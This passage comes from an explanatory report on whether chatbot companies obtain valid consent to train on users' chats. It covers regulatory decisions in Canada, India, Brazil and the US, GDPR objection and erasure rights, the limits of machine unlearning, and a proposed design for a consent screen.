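A clear advantage of Quebec's approach is that the regulator doesn't have to guess what each user meant by leaving a switch untouched. But Section 9.1 applies only to services that have privacy settings, so a company might try to escape it by offering none. That would be risky, since the company must also tell people about their right to withdraw consent.

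| Regulator | Scraped web data | Users' chats | Consent issue in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | No valid consent for the old models; implied consent acceptable with the new safeguards | Same as for web data | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | No valid consent, and OpenAI can't obtain it | Express consent needed for the old models; no finding on the new safeguards | Unresolved |
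| Quebec | OpenAI failed to show that people had been informed or had consented where necessary | Valid consent from account holders and app users, but not from others; default setting unlawful | Unresolved |

### What OpenAI agreed to change

OpenAI disputed the findings but made several commitments, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists. OpenAI would publish a plain explanation of its privacy practices for Canadians at the same time as the report. Within three months, people using the website without an account would see the notice about training before their first message. Within six months, OpenAI would give people copies of their data that are easier to understand and confirm that it doesn't use retired datasets to develop models. It also promised quarterly progress reports.

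These measures mostly improve the information users receive. OpenAI did not promise two things the regulators had recommended, a permanent, conspicuous warning in ChatGPT about sharing sensitive details and a plan for getting valid consent. That consent would generally have to be express for sensitive or unexpected uses. OpenAI also did not commit to turning training off by default in Quebec, which the Quebec regulator had recommended. That regulator can issue orders, unlike the federal commissioner, and says it may take further action.

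Canadian law may also change. In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal held that Facebook had failed to get meaningful consent before disclosing users' data to outside apps. One of those apps had 272 Canadian installations but may have exposed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians, according to CIPPIC (2026), a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026 and reserved judgment. Its ruling could affect how much companies can infer from a user accepting long terms. In June the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*).

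### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows a company to use personal data only with consent or for one of the "certain legitimate uses" listed in section 7. These include medical emergencies, disasters, court orders, state benefits and employment. Despite the similar name, they differ from legitimate interest in the GDPR because a company can't add to the list by showing that its own interest outweighs the user's.

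India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous with a clear affirmative action". This rules out treating an unchanged default setting as consent, about as firmly as the GDPR does. The Act also limits consent to the data needed for a stated purpose. In the Act's example, a woman using a telemedicine app agrees to let it use her health data and her phone's contact list. Her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical advice. A chatbot company would therefore do better to ask for consent to training separately than to include it in a general request for consent to run the service.

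One item on the list, section 7(a), allows a company to use data that a person has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she objects. Under a generous reading, this could permit an opt-out system in which a company tells users that it trains on their chats and treats everything they then type as voluntarily provided for that purpose.

The Act's example suggests a narrower reading. A customer gives a pharmacy her phone number and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the number to send it. She wants the receipt, so there is little need to ask her again. Someone who asks a chatbot about wine and antidepressants also wants an answer, but she has not provided her question to improve a future model. The narrower reading also fits the rest of the Act better, because the strict definition of consent would be almost pointless if a notice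 followed by silence were enough.

The Act doesn't apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. It gives the example of a woman who shares personal details while blogging on social media. Under the Act, a developer can train on those details without getting her consent or offering her an opt-out. If she also posts a photograph of her brother in hospital, his data remains protected unless he caused her to publish it, but a crawler will rarely be able to distinguish his data from hers.

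The law also exempts research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people and the work meets government standards. A developer might argue that training a model is research. The argument is more plausible for a university than for a company that trains on chats to improve a commercial product.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses the Act together with the 2025 rules that implement it. Under the timetable the government announced with those rules in November 2025, the provisions on consent, notice and legitimate uses take effect in May 2027. Companies that obtained a user's consent before then may keep using her data until she withdraws it, as long as they send her a notice as soon as they reasonably can. This should help only companies that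 had consent in the first place, though some may be tempted to treat every unchanged default setting as consent.

### How Brazil stopped Meta and let it resume

Brazil's data protection law recognises legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data, and Meta relied on it when it changed its privacy policy in June 2024 to allow AI training on public posts. On 2 July the regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) reports that the order covered all Meta's products, extended to people who didn't use them, and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance.

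The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the regulator's reasons. Posts and photographs can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law doesn't accept legitimate interest as a ground for using such data. Even for other data, people who had posted for friends and family, often years earlier, couldn't reasonably have expected Meta to train on it. Meta had also failed to show how training served the best interests of children, which Brazilian law requires.

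Meta also treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. It told people in the EU about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find the revised policy themselves and then take eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The size of the market is unlikely to explain the lack of notification, since Facebook had 102 million active users in Brazil.

Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, made the best argument against the order. He told Fortune (2024) that the regulator had punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce its plans clearly and in advance, and that other companies would learn to disclose less. That is a real risk when regulators act on what companies disclose. But Meta was only somewhat open, since it changed its privacy policy without notifying users, and it had already shown in Europe that it could be more open.

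Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator refused, because Meta had described improvements without saying when it would make them. It did give the company five more working days to prove that it had stopped. NDTV reported that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil during the dispute, including one for making WhatsApp stickers.

On 30 August the ANPD lifted the ban after approving a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, explain the training more clearly, and give both users and non-users a simpler opt-out form. It also promised to replace identifying details in the data before pretraining and to protect against re-identification. It still couldn't train on data from anyone under 18.

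The regulator had objected that legitimate interest can't justify the use of sensitive data, and the new notices and form don't resolve that objection. The regulator allowed training to resume because the plan had reduced the immediate risk of harm, and it left the question of whether Meta could lawfully rely on legitimate interest to its main inspection. That inspection was still open when the Future of Privacy Forum analysed the decisions. The August decision therefore lets Meta train on adults' data under these conditions, but it doesn't establish that the training is lawful.

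In December 2024 the ANPD also ordered X Corp to stop training on the data of under-18s within five days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*. The title names Meta, but the text describes an order to X.

### Contracts and changed terms in the United States

Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A company that wants to train on chats usually relies on its terms of service, and the question is whether the user agreed to them.

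American courts require less for consent than the GDPR does. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states said that a website can bind a user who never read its terms if it gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the user took some action that clearly showed agreement. Clicking a button can be enough. The websites in that case failed this test because their notice was in tiny grey type near a large, brightly coloured "continue" button. But a company that makes its notice easy to see can get agreement to the whole contract with one click.

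Consent to changes in an existing contract is harder to establish. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the same court considered a telephone company that had posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and a ban on class actions. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years and said nobody had told him about the new terms. The court held that he couldn't accept an offer he didn't know about, and that customers don't have to keep checking a website for changes to their contract.

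Anthropic's pop-up would probably meet this standard, because users had to respond to it. A company that only published new terms on its website would have a much weaker case, even if it gave users a month to opt out. Even when users have agreed to the terms and the contract is valid, the company's conduct can still be unfair or deceptive.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, warned in a February 2024 blog post that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. One of its precedents was a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information and then rented it to marketers. The settlement required it to get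 opt-in consent before applying such a policy change to data it already held.

The FTC's warning concerns changes that are both quiet and retroactive, and doesn't prohibit default-on training itself. Companies can avoid most of the risk by announcing a change and applying it only to future data. GitHub and Anthropic both did roughly that, although Anthropic's terms also covered resumed chats, which could contain messages users wrote under the old promise.

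The FTC could still challenge a well-announced default as unfair. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. An opt-out helps the company because users who can turn off training with one tap can avoid the injury, but only if they know about the option.

### Orders to delete models

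The closest FTC case to default-on training concerned Ever, a photo storage app. Its maker, Everalbum, had said it wouldn't apply facial recognition to users' photographs unless users turned the feature on. According to the FTC, from May 2018 the company gave that choice only to people in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU. For everyone else the feature was on automatically, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used some of their photographs to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

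Under a settlement completed in 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it developed with users' photographs and get express consent before using facial recognition again. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and other products derived from videos it had improperly reviewed.

These orders take away some of what a company gained by ignoring its users' choices, which a fine may not do. They are less useful as precedents because both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete the models. Everalbum had also broken a specific promise, and a company that openly describes its default has made no such promise.

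### State privacy laws

Some states go further. Connecticut's privacy law generally requires companies to get consent to use sensitive data, including data that reveals a health condition. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count. Since July 2026, companies covered by the law have also had to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

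As written, this would prevent a chatbot company from treating a switch that a Connecticut user left on as permission to train on her question about antidepressants. But state privacy laws of this type generally let companies do internal research to improve their products, and a company could argue that training qualifies. It could also argue that a chat stripped of identifiers is no longer personal data. Both arguments are weaker if human reviewers can still work out who wrote the chat.

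### Lawsuits over default-on training

In the best-known lawsuit about a training default, a LinkedIn Premium customer sued the company in California in January 2025, alleging that it had quietly introduced a training setting and had disclosed customers' private messages to others for AI training. LinkedIn denied this. The customer withdrew the case nine days later, and his lawyer told Reuters that LinkedIn had provided evidence that it hadn't used private messages for training. The court therefore never ruled on whether LinkedIn could lawfully turn the setting on for everyone.

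In November 2025 a customer sued Figma, which makes design software, in a federal court in California, alleging that it had enrolled users in AI training automatically and used their designs without permission. To win such a case, users must show not only that they never said yes, but also that the company broke a promise, that the contract doesn't cover the use, or that a statute forbids it.

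## What an opt-out or a withdrawal can undo

The FTC made Everalbum delete models it had built from users' photographs. By contrast, when a user turns off a training setting, the company usually only stops using her data in later training and leaves its existing models as they are. In Europe, three separate rights in the GDPR determine what else she can demand.

### Withdrawing, objecting and erasing

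| | Withdrawing consent (Article 7(3)) | Objecting (Article 21) | Erasure (Article 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone whose consent the company relies on | Anyone whose data the company uses on the basis of legitimate interest or a public task, for reasons relating to her situation | Anyone with a listed ground, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful use |
| When | At any time | At any time | Once a ground applies |
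| What the company must do | Stop the use that depended on consent | Stop, unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims | Delete the data without undue delay, unless an exception applies |

The company's legal basis determines whether a user is withdrawing consent or objecting, though the switch may look the same. A European who stops Google from training on her typed chats is objecting, because Google relies on legitimate interest for text. If she turns off audio training that she had previously turned on, she is withdrawing consent.

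Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. PANELFIT's *Right to Object*, an EU-funded guide, applies the same principle to objections, citing the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. To remove data that the company still holds, a user has to rely on the right to erasure in Article 17. A successful objection lets her demand erasure, but PANELFIT notes that some scholars find it unclear whether the company must erase the data automatically.

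The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent?* gives the example of a reader who cancels an online newsletter. The publisher must delete his data, including its profile of the articles he reads. The profile, like a model, is derived from data, so deleting the original data isn't always enough. But a profile of one person is easy to find, while a language model combines the words of millions of people.

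### When the opt-out arrives

If the woman who asked about wine and antidepressants had asked Claude, and had turned training off first, her question would have stayed out of ordinary training. Anthropic would have had nothing to remove from a model and would have lost only that chat as training data. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* promises ChatGPT users the same for "new conversations", which leaves the status of older ones unclear.

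If she opts out after Anthropic has stored the chat but before training on it, the company can still leave the chat out. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to stop using stored chats in future training runs, and deleting the chat has the same effect. Removing a chat at this stage takes little work, provided the company can tell which chats are hers. Cutting the link between a chat and her account protects her privacy, but the company may then be unable to find the chat and honour her opt-out. Google cuts this link for the copies that human reviewers see.

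The pause that the EDPB suggests between collecting data and training on it would give people more time to opt out at this stage.

If a training run has already begun when a user opts out, Anthropic leaves her data in it. Engineers could remove any of her chats that the model hasn't trained on yet, but the others have already changed the model's internal numbers, called weights. To undo that, they would have to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on any of her chats, then repeat the rest of the training without them. If they had shuffled the data, that copy might date from near the start of the run.

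After release, the company can filter the model's answers or retire the model, but it can't easily take her chat out. In May 2025, the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner told Meta's users that models incorporate training data "irrevocably" and that current technology can't remove its influence. An objection would therefore cover future training but not the training Meta had already done. Models that anyone can download are even harder to correct, and noyb points out that Meta can hardly recall its Llama models after publishing them.

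According to the EDPB, when a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They may consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved, what a remedy would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. An ordinary opt-out doesn't lead to such an order, because it stops the use of someone's data without showing that the use was unlawful.

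### How engineers try to make a model forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes the aim as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires that

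*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Approximate unlearning tolerates a limited difference. In the usual version, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in *S*) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. Larger values allow more of the forgotten data's influence to remain.

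The most direct method of exact unlearning is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. According to the survey, exact unlearning is computationally infeasible for large language models, and no company would repeat a training run for one user. But companies regularly train new models. If the next model starts from fresh weights and a dataset without the woman's chats, her opt-out takes full effect in that model. If it starts from the old model's weights, or is trained on text the old model generated, some of the influence of her chats may carry over.

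Sharded training reduces the work needed for exact removal. Engineers divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The system then combines the models' answers. If there are 20 equal shards and all of a user's data is in one of them, engineers can delete that data and retrain only that model, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 50 users spread at random across the 20 shards opt out between updates, engineers must retrain about 92% of the shards on average (1 − (19/20)^50). Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models because they need a lot of text.

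Approximate methods avoid retraining from scratch by adjusting the weights of the finished model. Engineers choose the text the model should forget and change the weights to make the model less likely to produce it, often by running the usual training adjustment in reverse. They also train on other text to preserve the model's general abilities, then test whether the model can still answer questions about the chosen text. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) calls these weight changes "efficient local updates".

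### Erased or only hidden

In TOFU, a common test of unlearning, researchers train a model on biographies of invented authors, apply an unlearning method and then ask the model about the authors. A model that can't answer appears to have forgotten them, but research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that it still contains the information.

*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that existing methods for deleting information from a model tend to hide it rather than erase it. It describes experiments in which a little extra training on related but harmless text brought the information back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise found that forgotten information returned after a few training steps.

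Other researchers recovered information without retraining the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that a model may pass a standard test and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered the information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate methods had left the information recoverable in models' intermediate layers, even when the models' outputs suggested that the methods had worked.

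Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Their method targets the minor components, and on three datasets it resisted recovery substantially better. This suggests that better methods could fix some of the weakness. But a model that resists one kind of attack may still contain the information, and an attacker may find another way to extract it.

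Whether it is enough to hide a user's data in a model's outputs depends on why she objects. If she fears that a chatbot will repeat her phone number to a stranger, making that very unlikely gives her most of what she wants, at least while the company controls access to the model. If she doesn't want to help build the product, suppressing the number doesn't address her objection.

The tests also differ from most chatbot users' situation. Researchers make a model memorise a biography and know what to look for afterwards, whereas a chat that appeared once in an enormous dataset may leave nothing anyone could recover. In that case the company has no leak to fix, but it also can't easily show the user that her chat no longer affects the model.

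The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data, so that the company can try unlearning techniques. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* calls it unacceptable to rely on such "untested, unproven and uncertain" technology to fulfil people's rights. The recent results support Privacy International's view on erasure, but unlearning could still be a useful extra safeguard against leaks.

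### Data the switch doesn't reach

Even an opt-out made in time covers only some of the data about a person. The brother photographed in hospital can't keep his sister's picture of him out of Meta's training by objecting himself. The Hamburg commissioner advised people in his position to ask the account holder to object, or to request that the picture be deleted. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) raised the same problem in a letter to Meta, using the example of children in other people's pictures.

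Meta has a separate objection form for information it gets from the public web or licenses from other companies. People without accounts can also use this form, which asks for more detail and supporting documents. Even if someone objects through it, another developer may have copied the same page. If a company has made personal data public and must erase it, Article 17 requires the company to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. It doesn't require this of a developer that only copied a page.

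Developers may also struggle to find one person's data in the text they collect from the web. Anthropic says it doesn't link such data to individuals, which limits its ability to find a requester's data. It invites people to report answers from Claude that contain their data, with details such as the prompt and a screenshot. A report could help stop a leak, but it would do little for someone who wants her data out of the training set and has never seen Claude repeat it.

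Feedback can bring data back into training after a user has refused. Anthropic may train on material that its customers report, even business customers, for example by giving an answer a thumbs up or down. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, as they stood in October 2025, a programmer who used the "/bug" command to report a fault in Claude Code, its coding assistant, sent the company the full conversation, including code. Anthropic kept it for five years and could use it to improve its products. The programmer took an action, unlike someone who leaves a default setting in place, but reporting a fault isn't obviously agreeing to have the conversation kept and used in this way.

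Anthropic's exception for chats that its safety systems flag is more defensible, since the company uses these chats to improve its internal safety models, enforce its rules and advance its safety research. If an opt-out covered flagged chats, people who misuse Claude could keep their chats away from the systems meant to catch misuse. But these systems sometimes flag harmless chats, and users can't opt those chats out.

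Opt-outs did not cover all data. In May 2025 the Hamburg commissioner told users that they couldn't object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbots. The Norwegian Consumer Council found the information on WhatsApp contradictory, because a notice said Meta wouldn't train on these conversations while the linked terms said it could.

### The dispute over Meta's deadline

In May 2025 noyb accused Meta of honouring only objections made before training began on the 27th. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025), Meta replied that users "can object at any time". The Norwegian Consumer Council repeated the complaint a week later, arguing that Meta couldn't impose a deadline because Article 21 of the GDPR has none.

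In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) told users to object before the end of May if they wanted to keep their past data out. It added that because training is irreversible, it may conflict with the right to erasure.

Two German regulators disagreed about what a late objection would do. The Bremen regulator (Landesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit Bremen, *KI*, 2025) said it would keep only later posts out of further training, though he also called its effect unclear and urged people to object immediately. The Hamburg commissioner said a late objection would be effective for future training and made no exception for older posts. If a user who joined Facebook in 2008 objected in June 2025, Meta could use her old posts again in its next model on Bremen's account, but not on Hamburg's. Hamburg's account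 fits Article 21 better, because the right to object covers her data regardless of when she posted it.

People could still object after 27 May, as Meta said, but its critics were right that a late objection achieved less. It is less clear whether Meta still uses a person's data when it runs a model it has already trained. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If Meta's model meets that test, running it doesn't involve the objector's personal data, so there is no processing left for her to stop. If it doesn't, Meta may still be processing her data, and a right to object "at any time" should apply to the model too, unless Meta has compelling grounds to continue. The Cologne court didn't settle this because it considered only the training.

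### Withdrawal that can't reverse training

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The law firm Bird & Bird takes this to mean, at a minimum, that people can withdraw consent through the same medium they used to give it, such as a website or email. On that reading, a switch that takes one tap to turn on or off complies, even though turning it off doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

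This is a reasonable reading, because under the same paragraph withdrawal leaves earlier use lawful. People also consent to things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney. But that rule doesn't cover continuing use. If a finished model still contains the user's personal data and the company has no other legal basis, Article 17 requires erasure. Retiring or retraining the model would achieve that, but the evidence so far suggests that approximate unlearning usually wouldn't. If the company kept running the model unchanged, withdrawing consent would be easy but wouldn't have the effect the law requires.

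An irreversible choice can therefore satisfy the rule if the finished model no longer contains the person's data, or if the company is prepared to replace the model. Article 7(3) also requires the company to tell people, before they consent, that they can withdraw and that withdrawal won't affect earlier use. To be honest about training, the company would also have to tell them that it may be unable to remove what a model has already learned.

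Default-on training has trouble meeting even the narrow reading. If doing nothing counted as consent, opting out could never be as easy as consenting, because it requires the user to do something. The Norwegian Consumer Council made a similar point about Meta, whose users could accept by doing nothing but had to work through several unclear steps to refuse. A user who discovers such a setting after six months can keep her chats out of the next model's training data, but she had no chance to refuse before the company trained on her earlier chats.

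## What valid consent to training would require

A company that wants valid consent has to ask users before it trains on their chats. The eight requirements below go a little further than the GDPR in places, mainly because chats reveal a lot about people and training is hard to reverse.

### Eight requirements

The company should ask about training on a separate screen from its terms of service, with no answer preselected. Claude's 2025 pop-up used a single Accept button for both. India's rules will require some of this separation. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that a company must present its privacy notice independently of other information, so that people can understand it on its own.

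Saying no should be as easy as saying yes. The California Privacy Protection Agency calls this "symmetry in choice". Its *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) gives the example of a screen that offers only "yes" and "ask me later", which fails because people can postpone the question but can't refuse. A choice between "yes" and "no" would pass. Under California law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern isn't consent, whatever the designer intended. The advisory's examples concern cookies and the sale of data, but a screen asking for consent to training can steer people in the same ways.

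Users who refuse to have their chats used for training should keep every feature and pay the same price. A company can't meet this requirement by pointing to a rival chatbot that doesn't train on chats, because the user would still have to give up the service she chose.

The stated purpose should be narrower than "improving our services", which could cover anything from fixing a typing error to building a facial recognition product. California's definition of consent requires a "narrowly defined particular purpose". A company could ask to train future versions of its chatbot, and would need new consent before selling the chats to another developer. A user's refusal should also cover chats the user rates. Under current practice it does not, which *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes as "automatic consent". A company could instead ask for permission to use a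 chat when the user rates it.

The consent screen should warn people that the company can't fully reverse training on their data. Otherwise, someone might agree as an experiment, thinking they can undo it later.

The company should attach a record of the user's answer to each chat, with the date and the version of the screen she saw. It needs this record to prove that she consented and to find her chats if she withdraws. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, note that developers often lose track of where data came from while preparing it, and that a firm using someone else's model may have no access to the original data. Unlinking chats from accounts gives users some privacy. The company could keep some of that privacy by labeling each chat with a random code and storing the key separately, though it could still trace the chat to its writer.

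If the purpose changes, the company should ask again and treat silence as a no. Indian law will generally require fresh consent for a new purpose, including model training. Consent under the GDPR has no fixed expiry, although Global Compliance News describes refreshing it periodically as best practice. People would learn to click without reading if they were asked often, so a yearly reminder of their current choice is probably enough when nothing has changed.

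Finally, a user can consent only for herself. The company should remove passages and images about other identifiable people, except public figures in their public roles, and leave out the whole chat if it can't. Microsoft says it tries to remove metadata and blur faces in images before training, according to King and colleagues. Text is harder to anonymize, because context can identify a person even without a name.

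### A sample screen

The following text, for an imaginary company, gives users the information they need:

> **May ExampleAI train its models on your chats?**
>
> If you say yes, we will use your new text chats, including any about your health or beliefs, to train future versions of the chatbot that everyone uses. Reviewers may read some, and we keep them for two years. We remove passages about other people, but may miss some.
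>
> You can change your answer in Settings. We'll stop using your chats in new training, but can't fully remove what a model has already learned.
>
> If you say no, you keep every feature at the same price.
>
> **Yes** | **No**

The two buttons should have the same size and colour. The screen mentions health and beliefs because the GDPR requires explicit consent for special category data unless another exception applies. It includes the words "that everyone uses" because one participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study was confused about whose chatbot the training affects.

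Valid consent also depends on when the company asks for it. A woman who opens a chatbot to ask whether she can drink wine with her antidepressant wants an answer, and may press any button to get it. The company could answer her first and show the consent screen afterwards, as long as training stays off until she responds.

### What services would have to change

| Requirement | Closest existing practice | What is missing |
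|---|---|---|
| Separate active choice | Claude's 2025 pop-up eventually required an answer | A question apart from the terms, with nothing preselected |
| Equal yes and no | Refusing in Claude's pop-up took one extra tap | Two matching buttons |
| No penalty for refusing | ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot largely meet this | Gemini ties training to chat history |
| Narrow purpose | ChatGPT has a separate switch for training | A list of the models and uses that a yes covers |
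| Warning about reversal | Anthropic's help pages explain that training already under way continues | The warning on the screen itself |
| Record attached to each chat | Anthropic can leave stored chats out of future training | A record that survives filtering and mixing |
| Renewal for a new purpose | Anthropic put its 2025 change to every active user | Silence or a careless click treated as a no |
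| Other people's data | Companies mask names, and Microsoft tries to blur faces | A reliable way to find passages about other people |

A company could make most of these changes quickly, since they involve wording, layout and policy. The record and the rule on other people's data would need new systems, and the rule may never work perfectly.

Apple's health features show that a large consumer company can ask for consent to specific uses of data. Pistilli and Trevelin praise them for requiring explicit consent before an app or researcher receives health data, and for letting users choose which data to share, with whom and for what purpose. Chatbots offer much less choice. Kwesi and colleagues audited 87 chatbot apps and identified nine types of privacy control, but none of them lets a user allow training for one purpose and refuse it for another.

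### Can any screen be enough?

Some critics would reject even a well-designed consent screen. Pistilli and Trevelin of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argue that people can consent to the initial use of their data but can't meaningfully consent to everything a model may later do with it. They call this the "consent gap" and attribute it to three problems.

One difficulty is scope. Suppose a voice actor agrees to let a company use his recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on them could also make his voice endorse a politician or read out hate speech, and he can't evaluate all these possibilities in advance. Another difficulty is time. The data still influences the model after consent ends, developers keep modifying the model, and its output may become training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent decay", in which each step takes the data further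 from what the person agreed to.

The third is what they call the autonomy trap. People normally use consent to control their own lives, but consenting to AI may reduce that control. Someone who shares her financial history may help build the algorithm a lender later uses to refuse her a loan.

The argument about scope is convincing for voices and faces, where a model can imitate a particular person. It is weaker for ordinary chats. The woman's question about wine will be one of millions, and the model is unlikely to produce anything people would recognise as hers. Consent also doesn't usually require foreseeing every consequence. A patient can agree to surgery if she understands the kind of risk, even though nobody can tell her exactly how she will recover. But a general-purpose chatbot has many uses, so a stated purpose can restrict what the company does with the woman's chats more easily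 than what other users do with the model.

People can consent to something irreversible if they know it can't be undone, so the consent screen has to state this. Renewing consent covers new uses that the company itself chooses, but not text that a model generates and another developer later collects, so part of the problem of time remains.

The autonomy trap is a good argument for regulating lenders, but it doesn't show that consent to training is impossible. A bank could build the same algorithm from other people's histories and refuse the woman a loan even if she had never shared her own, so her consent makes almost no difference to the outcome.

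Pistilli and Trevelin want to keep consent but place more responsibility on companies, for example through protective defaults. They are interested in Catherine Flick's proposal to treat informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations". On this view, people start with certain expectations, for example that strangers won't read their chats, and consent by giving up particular ones. This makes consent to AI more achievable, because the woman needs to know which expectations she is giving up, not how a neural network works. A short screen can list the main expectations.

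### Solove's case for weaker consent

Solove, a law professor, is more pessimistic in *Murky Consent* (2024), arguing that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. Solove considers treating inaction as consent the worst version, because inaction "signifies nothing". But even people who click "I agree" rarely understand the risks, and companies often manipulate them. Thousands of organisations also collect data about each person, too many for individual consent to be practical. Solove cites an estimate that reading the relevant privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year.

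In a book excerpt on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, Solove says that even after studying privacy for 25 years, he doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices. To evaluate one organisation properly, he would have to question its engineers and examine its algorithms and training data.

Solove also argues that asking for an explicit yes can make matters worse. A company that relies on silence knows its position is doubtful and may use the data cautiously, but with a documented yes it may feel entitled to do more. By this reasoning, the sample screen could make a company more confident than its users' understanding justifies.

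Solove proposes accepting that most consent is "murky" and letting it authorise only limited uses. Companies would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect users' reasonable expectations, put users' interests before their own, and avoid unreasonable risk. Solove applies the duty to respect expectations to AI training. If people don't reasonably expect a company to train on their data, mentioning it in a privacy notice isn't enough, whether the company uses an opt-in or an opt-out.

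Solove would allow opt-outs where the risk is low, which could give defenders of default-on training some support. But a chatbot used for questions about depression and medication is hard to describe as low-risk, and a company with a duty of loyalty would have trouble justifying why it preselected the option that benefits itself.

The problem of scale is less serious for AI training than for cookies. Someone who uses a few chatbots and several social networks would have to answer perhaps a dozen questions, one for each service. That is manageable, although it could become tiresome if every app with an AI feature asked too.

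The problem of understanding is harder to answer. Most of Treiman and colleagues' participants didn't read about the training, much as Solove would predict. But an uninformed refusal does far less harm than uninformed agreement, because a person who refuses keeps the same service and can change her mind. So an active choice protects people who object, even if many of those who agree haven't thought about it. Solove's duties would help protect those who agree carelessly, by stopping a company from treating their agreement as permission for anything it likes.

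Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, replies to Solove that judges already have a way to tell better consent from worse. In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), an American case about online terms that included a mandatory arbitration clause, the court asked four questions. Did the customer know she was agreeing to more than the service itself? Were the terms easy to find? Did the design of the button hide their importance? Did the company draw attention to terms that would change her usual rights? Elvy suggests adapting these questions to privacy.

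Anthropic's pop-up would do well on the second question and badly on the third. The sample screen should pass all four. But the questions test how a company presents a choice, and a user could still press "yes" on a clear screen without reading it. Elvy agrees with Solove that the law should prohibit some harmful practices even when people consent to them.

### Dynamic consent and the Swiss experiment

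Jane Kaye and colleagues developed "dynamic consent" for biomedical research in 2015 to improve on one-off permission. Participants choose which data to share and for what purposes, see how researchers use it, and can change their choices over time.

In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) tested part of this idea on chatbot data in Switzerland. Participants asked a chatbot at least two questions about upcoming ballot initiatives. The chatbot ran on Apertus, an open-source model that two Swiss universities developed. The researchers then asked participants whether they would donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model.

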